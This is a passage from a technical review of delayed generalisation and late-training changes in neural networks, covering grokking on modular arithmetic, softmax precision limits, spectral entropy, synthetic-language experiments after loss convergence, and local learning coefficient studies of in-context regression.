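In the simplest version, let D be the difference between the model's weights and the correct ones. The training loss is DᵀΣD, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, and the expected loss on new data is the squared length of D. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance ν, gradient descent shrinks both losses in proportion to

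$$e^{-4\eta\nu t}$$

where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. An error in a direction with little variance adds almost nothing to the training loss, so training corrects it slowly. On new data it counts as much as any other error.

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed threshold. The training loss gets low enough for 95% accuracy first, and the loss on new data gets there later, after a delay of about

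$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}, \qquad \lambda = d/N$$

With 1,000 dimensions and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 40 steps for 10,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples. Both losses fall smoothly throughout, even as they cross the threshold, so the sudden jump in accuracy comes from how accuracy is defined.

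So a late jump in accuracy alone is not evidence that a network has changed how it computes its answers. Accuracy exaggerates the jump on modular arithmetic, because it doesn't reflect a rise in the probability of the right answer until that answer becomes the most likely one. The restricted loss improves steadily over the same steps. Plotting training on a logarithmic axis also makes the jump look more sudden. In the division run, accuracy rose at some point between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is a short stretch on that axis but 90% of the run.

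The linear model doesn't explain some of these results. Its loss on new data falls from the beginning, while the validation loss on division rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the test loss dropped suddenly, and loss doesn't depend on an accuracy threshold. Their deletions also show that the network used different frequencies before and after the drop, whereas the linear model only gets closer to the same weights.

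### Rounding errors in the softmax

Many networks trained without weight decay never grok. Prieto and colleagues found that rounding can be the cause, because the logits keep growing after a network has fitted its training data. In the standard 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the right answer's logit is more than about 16 ahead of the others, the other terms disappear from the sum in the softmax. The right answer's computed probability is then exactly 1, its loss is exactly zero, and its gradient vanishes.

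Here the loss converges and learning stops, but only because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. The true loss is slightly above zero, and the network could still have learned from its gradient. When Prieto and colleagues did the softmax calculation in 64-bit precision, learning continued for longer and test accuracy rose further. In 16-bit precision, learning stopped earlier. Setting the gradient for the right answer to zero by hand had much the same effect as the rounding errors.

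They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. A network that had been stuck at chance on addition modulo 113 now grokked without weight decay, even though its weights grew substantially during training. This is strong evidence against the idea that weights have to shrink for a network to generalise.

In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that only scales up the logits, and the network generalised without a long period of overfitting first. They also eliminated this delay by giving each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input. This made the problems harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together.

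These results are compatible with competition between circuits. Logit scaling explains why useful changes come so slowly after the network has fitted the training problems, but not what the network will learn when it finally generalises. The interventions do rule out the simplest version of the competition explanation, in which weight decay is what makes the network generalise.

### Spectral entropy before and after the jump

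A progress measure would be more useful if it didn't require knowing the algorithm first. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such measure, the spectral entropy of the vectors just before the output layer. It is the logarithm of the vectors' effective rank divided by the logarithm of their number of dimensions, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

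Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 128 dimensions on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97, ten times, with a different random seed each time. The network reached perfect training accuracy after about 500 steps and generalised after an average of 14,360. Over that time, its spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, equivalent to its effective rank falling from about 44 to 19. In five further runs, the network's main directions lined up with the waves of the circular algorithm as the entropy fell.

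Truong and colleagues report that entropy collapsed before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average, and they give 0.609 as the critical threshold. The threshold is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is the average entropy at generalisation in the same ten runs. Those entropy values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalised while still above the threshold. They measured the 1,020-step lead with a separate criterion, a fall in entropy of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. On the table of rearrangements of five objects, where networks generalised much faster, entropy met that criterion before generalisation in only five of ten runs.

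They also used the entropy to forecast how many steps remained before the network generalised. The entropy explained about half of the variance in that number, far more than the size of the weights did, but the forecast for a single run was uncertain by about 6,000 steps either way.

One experiment tested whether the fall in entropy causes generalisation. It mixed 10% of another example's representation into each representation during training, which kept the entropy up and delayed generalisation by 5,020 steps on average (p = 0.044). When the weights were also forced to keep the same overall size as in normal training, the delay was 8,304 steps, and two of 30 networks failed to generalise within 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that disturbing the representations slows generalisation, but it is less clear that entropy is the reason, because mixing in part of another example also makes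 every prediction harder. The longer delay in the second version suggests that controlling the size of the weights has an effect of its own.

A fall in entropy isn't enough for generalisation. Truong and colleagues saw entropy fall in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simpler networks without attention, that never grokked and showed almost no sign of the circular algorithm. They suggest that this architecture doesn't favour the right kind of features, but MLPs can grok modular addition. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), two MLPs and a transformer all generalised, though one of the MLPs took 80,000 steps, and the embeddings of all three concentrated on a few frequencies. The failures Truong and colleagues saw may therefore be due more to the training settings or the length of the runs than to the architecture.

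Representations can also keep changing after the network has generalised. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured the effective rank of the embedding matrix in MLPs trained on modular arithmetic. In one setting, it was about 48 when the network grokked and about 12 after much longer training. The drop in rank came at least 10,000 steps after the jump in accuracy. In a transformer, 87% of the drop had happened by the time accuracy jumped. This fell to 25% when Truong added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations and is used in some form in most language models.

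The two measures are compatible because one describes the activations before the output and the other describes the embeddings, so the timing of a reorganisation depends on what researchers measure. Truong also dates the late compression relative to test accuracy, so it is unclear how much the cross-entropy loss was still falling at that point.

### One seed that groks and one that doesn't

Whether a network groks can depend on its random seed. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights on ordinary addition of whole numbers with sums up to 999, using one token for each number. There are about 500,000 such problems, and training went through them roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW and seed 42, the network reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With seed 123, test accuracy never rose above chance.

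The second network never reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, so it had not met the usual condition for grokking. The experiment therefore shows that seeds matter, but not that they decide the outcome after two networks have fitted the data equally well. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often grokking fails.

Truong and colleagues give a better idea of how much successful networks vary. In five runs with identical settings, the time to generalise ranged from 9,200 to 26,500 steps. A researcher who stopped at step 15,000 could have concluded that some of these networks had finished learning without generalising.

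In Fu and colleagues' experiment, even networks that generalised did not learn the expected features. Linear probes on the embeddings could not recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. They argue that the task doesn't require remainders, since a table of sums up to 999 is the same whether or not the numbers eventually wrap around.

Addition of numbers with up to nine digits does require the features, because the model splits each number into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. Fu and colleagues found that networks trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser, all developed the features, and that probes recovered these remainders almost perfectly. Training and test accuracy rose together, without a grokking phase. There are far too many nine-digit problems to memorise, so a network can't do well on a small training set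 before it does well on the test problems.

### From repeated tables to one pass through text

Small arithmetic tasks are useful for finding causes because researchers can change one thing and retrain the network. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies to show which computation produced the answers. Prieto and colleagues turned a network that had stopped learning into one that generalised by changing the softmax. Nobody can run such controlled tests on the checkpoints of a finished language model, where data, learning rate and many abilities change together.

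The same simplicity limits how far these results apply to language models. The experiments need a training set small enough to memorise and many passes over it. A language model typically sees most of its text once or a few times, and its validation loss stays close to its training loss. It has no long period in which it gets every training example right but fails on all new ones.

A language model also has to learn many things from text at once. One part of it could go through a late change like the one in modular addition while progress elsewhere kept lowering the average loss. The arithmetic experiments make this plausible, but showing that it happens in real pretraining would take evidence from language models.

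Fu and colleagues tracked a comparable feature in a transformer they trained on a single pass through about 9.4 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured how well a probe could recover remainders from the model's number embeddings. The probe's accuracy and the strength of the periodic signal both rose smoothly from the start.

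## Synthetic language experiments that continue after convergence

Text generated by a known random process is unpredictable, like human writing, but researchers can calculate the lowest loss a model can achieve on it, as they can for arithmetic tables. Liu and colleagues used such text in the most direct test of whether a language model keeps learning after its loss converges.

### Three sources of text with known floors

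The first source was a probabilistic grammar. It generates a sentence of up to 32 tokens by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols with pairs of others, using rules picked at random. The grammar has 50 hidden symbols and a vocabulary of 200 tokens. The rules themselves are also random, so the sentences have no meaning. Each hidden symbol covers a stretch of the sentence, much as "noun phrase" covers "the old dog" in English. In the three downstream tasks, A, B and C, the correct answer is the most probable symbol over a stretch of 32, 16 or 8 tokens, respectively.

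The hidden Markov model had 100 hidden states and produced 16 tokens at a time. Its tasks were to identify the hidden state at the sixth or tenth position. The third source was a version of OPT with 125 million parameters, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens and to sentences of 24 tokens. Its tasks came from two standard tests of English. In SST-2, the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and in QNLI, whether a passage answers a question.

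The models learned to fill in masked tokens. The true probability of token c at a masked position is

$$\Pr(c \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{sentence with } c)}{\sum_{c'} \Pr(\text{sentence with } c')}$$

and each generator gives the probability of a whole sentence. Averaging −ln of these probabilities gives the floors of 3.196 for the grammar, 3.758 for the Markov model and 1.865 for OPT. Guessing evenly among 200 tokens would give a loss of 5.30.

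To see what a model had learned, the researchers concatenated its vectors for all the tokens in a sentence and trained a linear probe on the result. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so that a falling learning rate could not explain differences between checkpoints from the same run.

### Accuracy after the loss flattens

The main runs used plain SGD, the optimiser in the drift theorem. After the loss had levelled off, a 235-million-parameter transformer trained on the grammar gained 1.6 percentage points on task C, and a 67-million-parameter LSTM trained on the Markov text gained 4.0 points on the tenth hidden state.

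Both networks also moved to flatter parts of the loss surface. Over about 95,000 steps, the transformer's Hessian trace fell from 22.82 at the first measurement to 9.95 at the third and 7.84 at the last. The LSTM's fell from 3.84 to 1.31 over about 27,000 steps. Most of the drop happened early, but the trace kept falling more slowly after the loss seemed to level off.

Runs with AdamW showed the same pattern for a 41-million-parameter transformer trained on the grammar and a 235-million-parameter one trained on OPT text. The OPT result is weak evidence because the probe's accuracy on QNLI stayed between about 53% and 58%, and chance is 50%.

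The gains are small, and each comes from a single pretraining run. On task C, repeating the probe with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.6 points for a similar transformer, so probe noise alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 1.6 points. But these repeats don't show how much the result would vary across pretraining runs.

Even with plain SGD, the drift in the theorem looks too slow at this batch size to explain the flattening alone. For the drift to lower the trace from 9.95 to 7.84, the trace would have to change by roughly 600 per unit of distance the weights move. The theorem also assumes fresh examples at every step, but this run went through its 20 million sentences about 19 times. Something else, such as the last of the ordinary progress towards the floor, may have caused much of the flattening.

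Liu and colleagues also trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on OpenWebText, a collection of real web pages. Between steps 400,000 and 1,400,000, its accuracy on film reviews rose by 1.25 points and the trace of its Hessian fell from 14.36 to 13.69. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, so "converged" can only mean that the loss had plateaued. The trace is also less certain here, because they estimated it from the squared length of the gradient on tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, which equals the trace at the lowest possible loss but not in general above it.

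### The remaining distance to the floor

When trained with AdamW on synthetic text from the grammar, the 235-million-parameter transformer reached a loss of 3.204, which is 0.008 above the minimum. Liu and colleagues treat models with losses from 3.204 to 3.208 as having nearly the same loss. The difference is small relative to the total loss, but the KL divergence, the part that training can still reduce, is 50% larger at 3.208 than at 3.204.

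The paper's appendix addresses this with a plot of the logarithm of the KL divergence for the long SGD run, and describes the models as "saturating" on this measure too. The plot rules out a large late improvement in prediction, but not a small one. Its vertical axis covers about seven units, from −5 to 2, and a fall in KL from 0.010 to 0.008 is only 0.22 units, or about 3% of the plot's height. The model could therefore still close a fifth of its remaining gap to the lowest possible loss while the curve looks saturated.

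A KL of 0.008 also leaves the model something to learn. By Pinsker's inequality, the average share of probability on the wrong tokens could be as high as √(0.008/2), or about 6.3%. With errors of that size, the model could still be missing some of the grammar's structure.

The experiment shows that representations can improve while the loss is very near its minimum and changes too little to notice, but not that a model keeps learning while its loss is exactly constant. This is still a problem for anyone who uses the loss to decide when to stop, because losses of 3.204 and 3.196 would both be printed as 3.20 to two decimal places. To establish the stronger claim, researchers would need to compare checkpoints with the same KL, or start a run from an exact minimum and observe the model moving away from it.

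### Equal loss from different training

Accuracy differs more between training methods than between checkpoints. Liu and colleagues trained a second 235-million-parameter transformer on the grammar, adding an objective designed to spoil its representations. At intervals, they fitted a linear classifier for the downstream task on one set of labelled sentences, then adjusted the network to make that classifier do badly on another set. They also kept training the network to predict masked tokens.

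The results on the grammar, with the lookup table of true probabilities for comparison, were:

| Method | Loss | Task A | Task B | Task C | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training (AdamW) | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% | 55.7% | 8.01 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% | 50.2% | 19.34 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% | – | – |

The lookup table has the lowest loss but the worst accuracy, so better prediction does not by itself make the hidden symbols easier to read. A transformer might still improve its representations as a side effect of closing the remaining KL gap to the floor, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee it.

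The adversarial comparison shows that networks of the same architecture can have very nearly the same loss and noticeably different representations. It doesn't show what ordinary training does late in a run, because the adversarial procedure used the downstream labels to worsen downstream performance. Its KL was also about a quarter larger than that of normal training.

Larger models had better representations too. Among transformers with almost the same loss on the grammar, accuracy on task B rose from 40.4% at 9 million parameters to 50.5% at 950 million, while the Hessian trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6. To compare traces fairly across sizes, Liu and colleagues copied the smaller networks' weights into a larger network that computes the same function. A large network can therefore represent every solution a small one can, as well as flatter ones. They argue that larger models do better because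 training finds these flatter solutions. The correlation supports their argument, but size changes many things besides flatness that could also affect accuracy.

Later work found the same kind of difference in models trained on real text but explains it another way. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimiser for models of up to 3 billion parameters. They attribute the improvement to how close together the best weights for different data sources lie, not to flatness. Their study does not replicate the late-training result, because the models differ in optimiser rather than in how long they trained after convergence. In some cases, longer pretraining led to worse results after fine-tuning, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

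### Why the flattest bracket solution transfers

For the bracket language, Liu and colleagues proved that, among one-layer transformers that restore the masked bracket perfectly, the flattest solution counts brackets.

The network uses attention to compute h, a weighted average of the token vectors. Neuron i has activation aᵢ, which is zero unless its input is positive. It contributes uᵢaᵢ to the output, where uᵢ is its output weight. The contributions must add up to 1 if the missing bracket is an opening one and −1 if it is a closing one.

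When the squared error is zero, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the average squared length of the output's gradient. An active neuron adds aᵢ² to this through its output weight, and uᵢ²‖h‖² through its input weights. Since x² + y² is never less than 2xy for positive numbers, summing over the active neurons gives

$$\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + u_i^2\lVert h\rVert^2\right) \;\ge\; 2\lVert h\rVert \sum_i |u_i a_i| \;\ge\; 2\lVert h\rVert\,\Big|\sum_i u_i a_i\Big| = 2\lVert h\rVert$$

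The last step holds because a correct output is always 1 or −1. The two sums are equal only if the contributions of all active neurons have the same sign. If one neuron contributes 3 and another −2, the output is still 1, but the bound in the middle is five times larger than it needs to be. A network that memorises with random neurons relies on this kind of cancellation, which makes its solution sharper.

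The length of h is smallest, at 1/√T, when attention weights all T tokens equally. To reach the minimum, a network must therefore average the tokens evenly and avoid cancellation. Each active neuron must also balance its two terms.

The rest of the proof shows that, for sentences of at least six tokens, these conditions force the neurons to count brackets. Without cancellation, a neuron can respond to sentences missing an opening bracket or to sentences missing a closing one, but not both. The balance condition makes its response equally strong for every sentence it responds to. There are enough different sentences that this is possible only if the neuron gives every bracket position the same weight, which means it adds up the brackets.

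The downstream task is to measure the imbalance in random strings of brackets, most of which could never appear in the pretraining data. The counting neurons already encode this imbalance, so only the output weights need refitting, using a sample that includes, for each kind of bracket, a string with a surplus of that kind. The chance that a random sample lacks either of these falls exponentially with the number of strings in it.

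The proof explains how a useful solution can be flatter than a memorised one with the same loss, but it doesn't show that SGD will reach the flatter one. In this language the rest of the sentence fully determines the missing bracket, so at zero loss every example's gradient is zero, and plain SGD has no gradient noise to push it from the memorised solution to the counting one. The drift theorem requires unpredictable text, so it doesn't apply to this task, and the two theorems together don't prove that SGD will find useful features in any one language.

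### Grammatical rules that appear after accuracy saturates

Two later experiments used longer training runs and found much bigger changes, but they defined convergence by accuracy rather than loss. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a transformer learns that sentences have nested structure or learns only a rule about word order.

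One task was to turn a statement into a question. For example, "The dog will chase the cat that can climb" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can climb?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause, and both rules produce this question. For "The dog that can climb will chase the cat", the main-clause rule produces a question that starts with "Will", but the first-auxiliary rule produces one that starts with "Can". The training set contained only sentences on which both rules agree, and the generalisation test used sentences on which they differ.

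The second task was to change a verb's tense, which requires the verb to agree with its subject rather than a nearer noun. The third used nested brackets of 20 types and tested the network on nesting patterns that did not occur in training.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers, using ten random seeds for each depth, for 300,000 steps (400,000 on the bracket task). Accuracy on new sentences like those in the training data levelled off early. When earlier researchers would have stopped training, average accuracy on the generalisation test was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, it had risen to roughly 90% for questions and 80% for tense at the best depth. Earlier studies had reported that ordinary transformers fail these tests, which Murty and colleagues attribute partly to stopping too soon.

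Depth also mattered. On questions and tense, most seeds at intermediate depths eventually passed 80%, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Longer training, at least up to 300,000 steps, was therefore not enough by itself.

The cross-entropy loss may have kept falling after accuracy saturated. But both rules fit the training sentences perfectly, so a lower loss on those sentences could not directly favour the main-clause rule. The preference must come from how the network represents the rules or how the optimiser reaches them. Perhaps one rule lets the network raise its logits with smaller changes to the weights.

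They also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, could reproduce each transformer's computation. This "tree-structuredness" increased during training in all the networks and was highest at the depth that generalised best. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention also grew in all of them, but neither predicted which depth would generalise best. So these networks came to use nested structure while their weights were growing, which is further evidence that generalisation doesn't depend on the weights shrinking.

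Tree-structuredness is a less decisive measure than the deletions in the modular addition experiments. The comparison covered only three depths on each task, and tree-structuredness also rose in networks that failed the test. The trees that best matched those networks were close to the correct grammatical analysis. A network can therefore reorganise in a linguistically sensible way without changing its answers on new kinds of sentence.

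### Two-step reasoning and the circuit that forms late

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964".

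They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. The training set contained all the single facts and a random selection of two-step facts, with 7.2 two-step facts for each single fact that could appear in one. They kept 5% of the single facts out of all two-step training examples, to test whether the network could combine facts it had only seen alone.

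An eight-layer transformer got more than 99% of the training facts right after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen combinations of the 95% of facts that were not held out never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many and more than 1,000 passes through the training set. On combinations of the held-out 5%, the model was still failing after 2 million steps.

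To find out what changed, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing. They ran the network on a prompt, then ran it again with one token replaced. They copied a single internal vector from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the network was using that vector to compute its answer. They also used the output layer to convert internal vectors into token scores, to see which entity each vector most resembled.

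The circuit works in two stages. In the lower layers, the network looks up the first fact and stores the linking entity, Michelle in the example, at the position of the first relation. It also carries the second relation forward at that relation's position. The upper layers then combine the vectors at these two positions to look up the second fact.

The first stage formed before the second. When training accuracy saturated, the linking entity was already present in the middle of the network, but changing the vector that contained it hardly affected the answer. That effect grew strongly over the following training steps. Someone probing the early checkpoint could have found Michelle and wrongly concluded that the network was reasoning through her.

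They traced the circuit on 300 training examples that the network answered correctly throughout this period. Its top answers stayed the same while the computation behind them changed, so this is a clear case of reorganisation after accuracy has saturated. However, the loss on those examples could still have been falling.

Wang and colleagues explain the transition by how much each solution has to store. When there are 7.2 two-step facts for every single fact, memorising everything takes 8.2 times as much storage as the single facts alone. The two-stage circuit has to store the single facts at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. A higher ratio should therefore favour the circuit more strongly. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before training accuracy had saturated, so the delay disappeared. Increasing the number of entities at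 a fixed ratio made little difference, and stronger weight decay sped up the transition.

The same circuit explains why the failure is permanent. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, but training doesn't store a fact there unless some training example uses it in that step. The held-out facts are stored in the lower layers, where the second step can't use them. More training on the same data doesn't help, because the network already answers every training example without the missing copies. Transformers did generalise to facts that had appeared only on their own in training when the task was to compare the attributes of two entities, so the failure is specific to the kind of reasoning and the circuit it requires.

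### From known floors to human text

Researchers can measure late progress much more precisely when they know how the text was made. Suppose the penalties for individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5. An average over a million of them is uncertain by about 0.0015, nearly as much as the difference between losses of 3.204 and 3.206. Researchers can remove much of this noise by using the true probabilities to calculate the KL at each masked position, because the KL doesn't depend on which token happened to occur there.

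Researchers who know how their data was generated can also compare the network with an exact algorithm. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from trees and controlled how far apart tokens could influence each other. Their transformers came close to the exact algorithm for inferring the hidden parts of the tree, and they learned correlations over increasingly long distances, one level of the tree at a time. When the loss was flat, researchers could then test for something specific, such as whether the network had learned the top level.

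The simplifications that make the floor calculable also make the late changes easier to produce. A grammar with 50 symbols uses the same few rules in every sentence, so a large transformer can get very close to the floor. Human text contains many rare names, facts and constructions that a model may never finish learning. A model's loss on human text can flatten because the model is too small or has too little data, even though much of the text remains predictable in principle. In that case, the remaining possible improvement in prediction could be far larger than 0.008.

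The downstream tasks are also unusually favourable. For the grammar and the Markov text, the task is to predict the hidden variables that generated each sentence, and the sentences come from the same source as the pretraining data. Any representation that follows the generator more closely should do better on these tasks. Human writing has no equivalent list of hidden variables, and a task that people care about may depend on something that late training does not change or makes worse.

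## Late changes that simplify a network or remove an ability

In most of the experiments on arithmetic and synthetic languages, networks that changed late in training got better at something. Late training can also simplify a network without making it more reliable on unusual inputs, or remove an ability the network had already learned.

### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's weights can vary without raising the loss. The more freely they can vary, the lower the LLC and the simpler the solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can compute the same function. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the LLC to follow two small transformers through training.

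The definition starts from a minimum of the loss and the volume V(ε) of all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out.

Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the width of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is 100w², the interval is ten times narrower but the exponent is still 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the exponent is 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A network with d weights that all affect the loss quadratically has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC is a rough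 count of the weights the network uses.

This makes the LLC quite different from the trace of the Hessian. In the two-weight example, the solution became flatter but no simpler as the weights drifted along the valley. The trace fell, but the LLC stayed at 1/2 because only the direction up the walls changes the loss, and it does so quadratically.

### Estimating complexity by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that Lau and colleagues had developed. It starts from a checkpoint w* and takes a random walk, in which every step combines the gradient of the loss, some added noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

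$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

where ℓₙ is the loss on n examples, the expectation is the average loss along the walk, and β is an inverse temperature (a larger β keeps the walk closer to low-loss weights).

If the pull is weak enough to ignore, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) for each quadratic direction. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, as in the definition. A quartic direction adds 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing.

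If the pull is too weak, the walk can move to a better solution, and if the step is too large, the estimate can diverge. Hoogland and colleagues ran ten walks of 5,000 steps at each checkpoint of their regression network and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each walk.

### Loss against complexity

The LLC matters in Bayesian statistics because it helps determine which solutions become most probable as data accumulate. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on n examples. The free energy of a region of weights is lower when the region has more of the resulting probability. Watanabe's formula for it, without its smaller terms, is

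$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The loss is multiplied by the number of examples, n, and the complexity (the LLC) only by log n, so accuracy matters more as data accumulate. If a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one but an LLC 10 lower, the simple solution is more probable up to about 9,100 examples, and the accurate one after that. With the same difference in LLC but a difference in loss of only 0.001, the change happens at about 117,000 examples.

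The formula therefore predicts progressively more accurate and more complex solutions. When two solutions have the same loss, it favours the simpler one at any n, which could explain why a network simplifies while its loss is flat. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex solution in the first place. They treat late simplification as an open theoretical problem. The relation between Bayesian updating and gradient descent is also an open problem.

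### A regression network that simplifies

Hoogland and colleagues saw this most clearly in a network with about 50,000 weights that learns linear regression from its prompt. Each prompt has its own four hidden coefficients. It contains pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is the sum of the four numbers in x, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise. The network has to predict y for the next x. Doing this well requires in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to predict better without changing the weights.

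Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into five stages at the points where the estimated LLC levelled off. In the first 1,000 steps (LR1), the network learned to ignore the examples and predict roughly zero, the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 (LR2), it learned to use the examples. The LLC then fell through LR3 and LR4, which lasted until step 320,000. The researchers found no significant changes in LR5, the rest of the 500,000-step run.

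During LR3 and LR4, many of the 64 weights in the final layer normalisation, one for each dimension of the activations, collapsed to zero. Many of the output layer's weights collapsed at the same time, so the network's predictions came to depend on a handful of dimensions. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier normalisation layers, especially the one before the first attention block. Training used no weight decay, so the simplification must come from the implicit bias of training.

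Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these collapses explain part of the fall in the LLC. When a dimension's normalisation weight and bias are both zero, the output weights that multiply it can take any value without affecting the prediction. But this argument applies only when both are exactly zero, and in real networks they only get close. Other possible causes include attention heads that came to attend to the same positions whatever the prompt contained, and token embeddings that lost most of one of their five dimensions.

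The network kept improving on typical prompts during LR3 and LR4, so its loss was still falling, even if it had nearly levelled off. But its predictions got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs (more than about three times the usual variance), mainly between steps 75,000 and 130,000. Only about one training input in 60 is as long as a typical input with three times the variance, so training rarely penalised these errors. Predictions for unusually large coefficients kept improving over the same period, so the network did not become more fragile in general.

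This is good evidence that a network can reorganise over hundreds of thousands of steps after most of the improvement in its loss has happened. It is weaker evidence that a network can change while its loss stays constant, because the collapse may have produced the last small gains on typical prompts.

In the same run, the Hessian trace, which measures sharpness, began to rise at about step 120,000 while the LLC was still falling, so the network was becoming sharper and simpler at once. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic text became flatter after their loss levelled off, but we can't infer from flatness alone whether those models also became simpler as measured by the LLC.

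### The last stage of a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model with about three million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model first learned short word patterns, then developed a circuit for repeating patterns from its prompt. They found no significant change in the model's structure or behaviour during the final stage of training, LM5, which began at step 17,000. In three of five runs with different seeds, their procedure split LM5 into further stages, but the late estimates were too noisy for them to draw conclusions.

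LM5 is therefore not a known case of late simplification. Hoogland and colleagues tested for particular kinds of structure, so the language model could have changed during LM5 in ways they didn't measure. Its LLC did fall earlier, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the repetition circuit was forming, but they could not say exactly why.

### A general solution that gives way to memorised tasks

In Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiment, every prompt had new coefficients. If training instead reuses a fixed set of M coefficient lists, or tasks, the network can do better by memorising them. For *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million weights each, using values of M between 1 and 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of tasks.

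Two known methods of prediction are good solutions. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients from the examples in the prompt, with a penalty on large values, and works equally well for new tasks. The specialised solution compares the examples with every memorised task and averages the tasks, giving each a weight of

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.125 in this experiment. A task whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's gets about 1/55 of its weight. For any finite M, this method has the lowest possible training loss, but on a new task it still answers with a mixture of old ones.

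The networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the specialised solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Networks trained on very few tasks went almost straight to the specialised solution, and those trained on 362 or more approached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. Memorising more tasks takes a more complex network, and its advantage in loss shrinks as M grows, because many random tasks cover the space almost as well as an unlimited supply. At intermediate M, the simpler ridge solution should therefore come first and the more accurate one later. The estimates partly support this, since the LLC of fully trained specialised networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge network at about the values of M where the detour appeared.

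But the LLC of the specialised networks stopped rising once the number of tasks exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that these networks only partly implemented the specialised method. The formula also predicts that every network trained on a finite number of tasks will eventually stop approximating ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have had too little capacity or training, or that gradient descent may really differ from Bayesian updating.

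Complexity rose in this transition but fell in LR3 and LR4. The loss also had not converged in the strict sense, because a network that uses ridge regression still has a higher loss than the minimum achievable on its training tasks.

### Losing an ability with fixed features

The same rise and fall can happen in a network whose hidden representations barely change. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained networks with random, nearly fixed hidden features on this kind of regression. Error on new tasks fell over roughly the first million prompts and began to rise again after about ten million.

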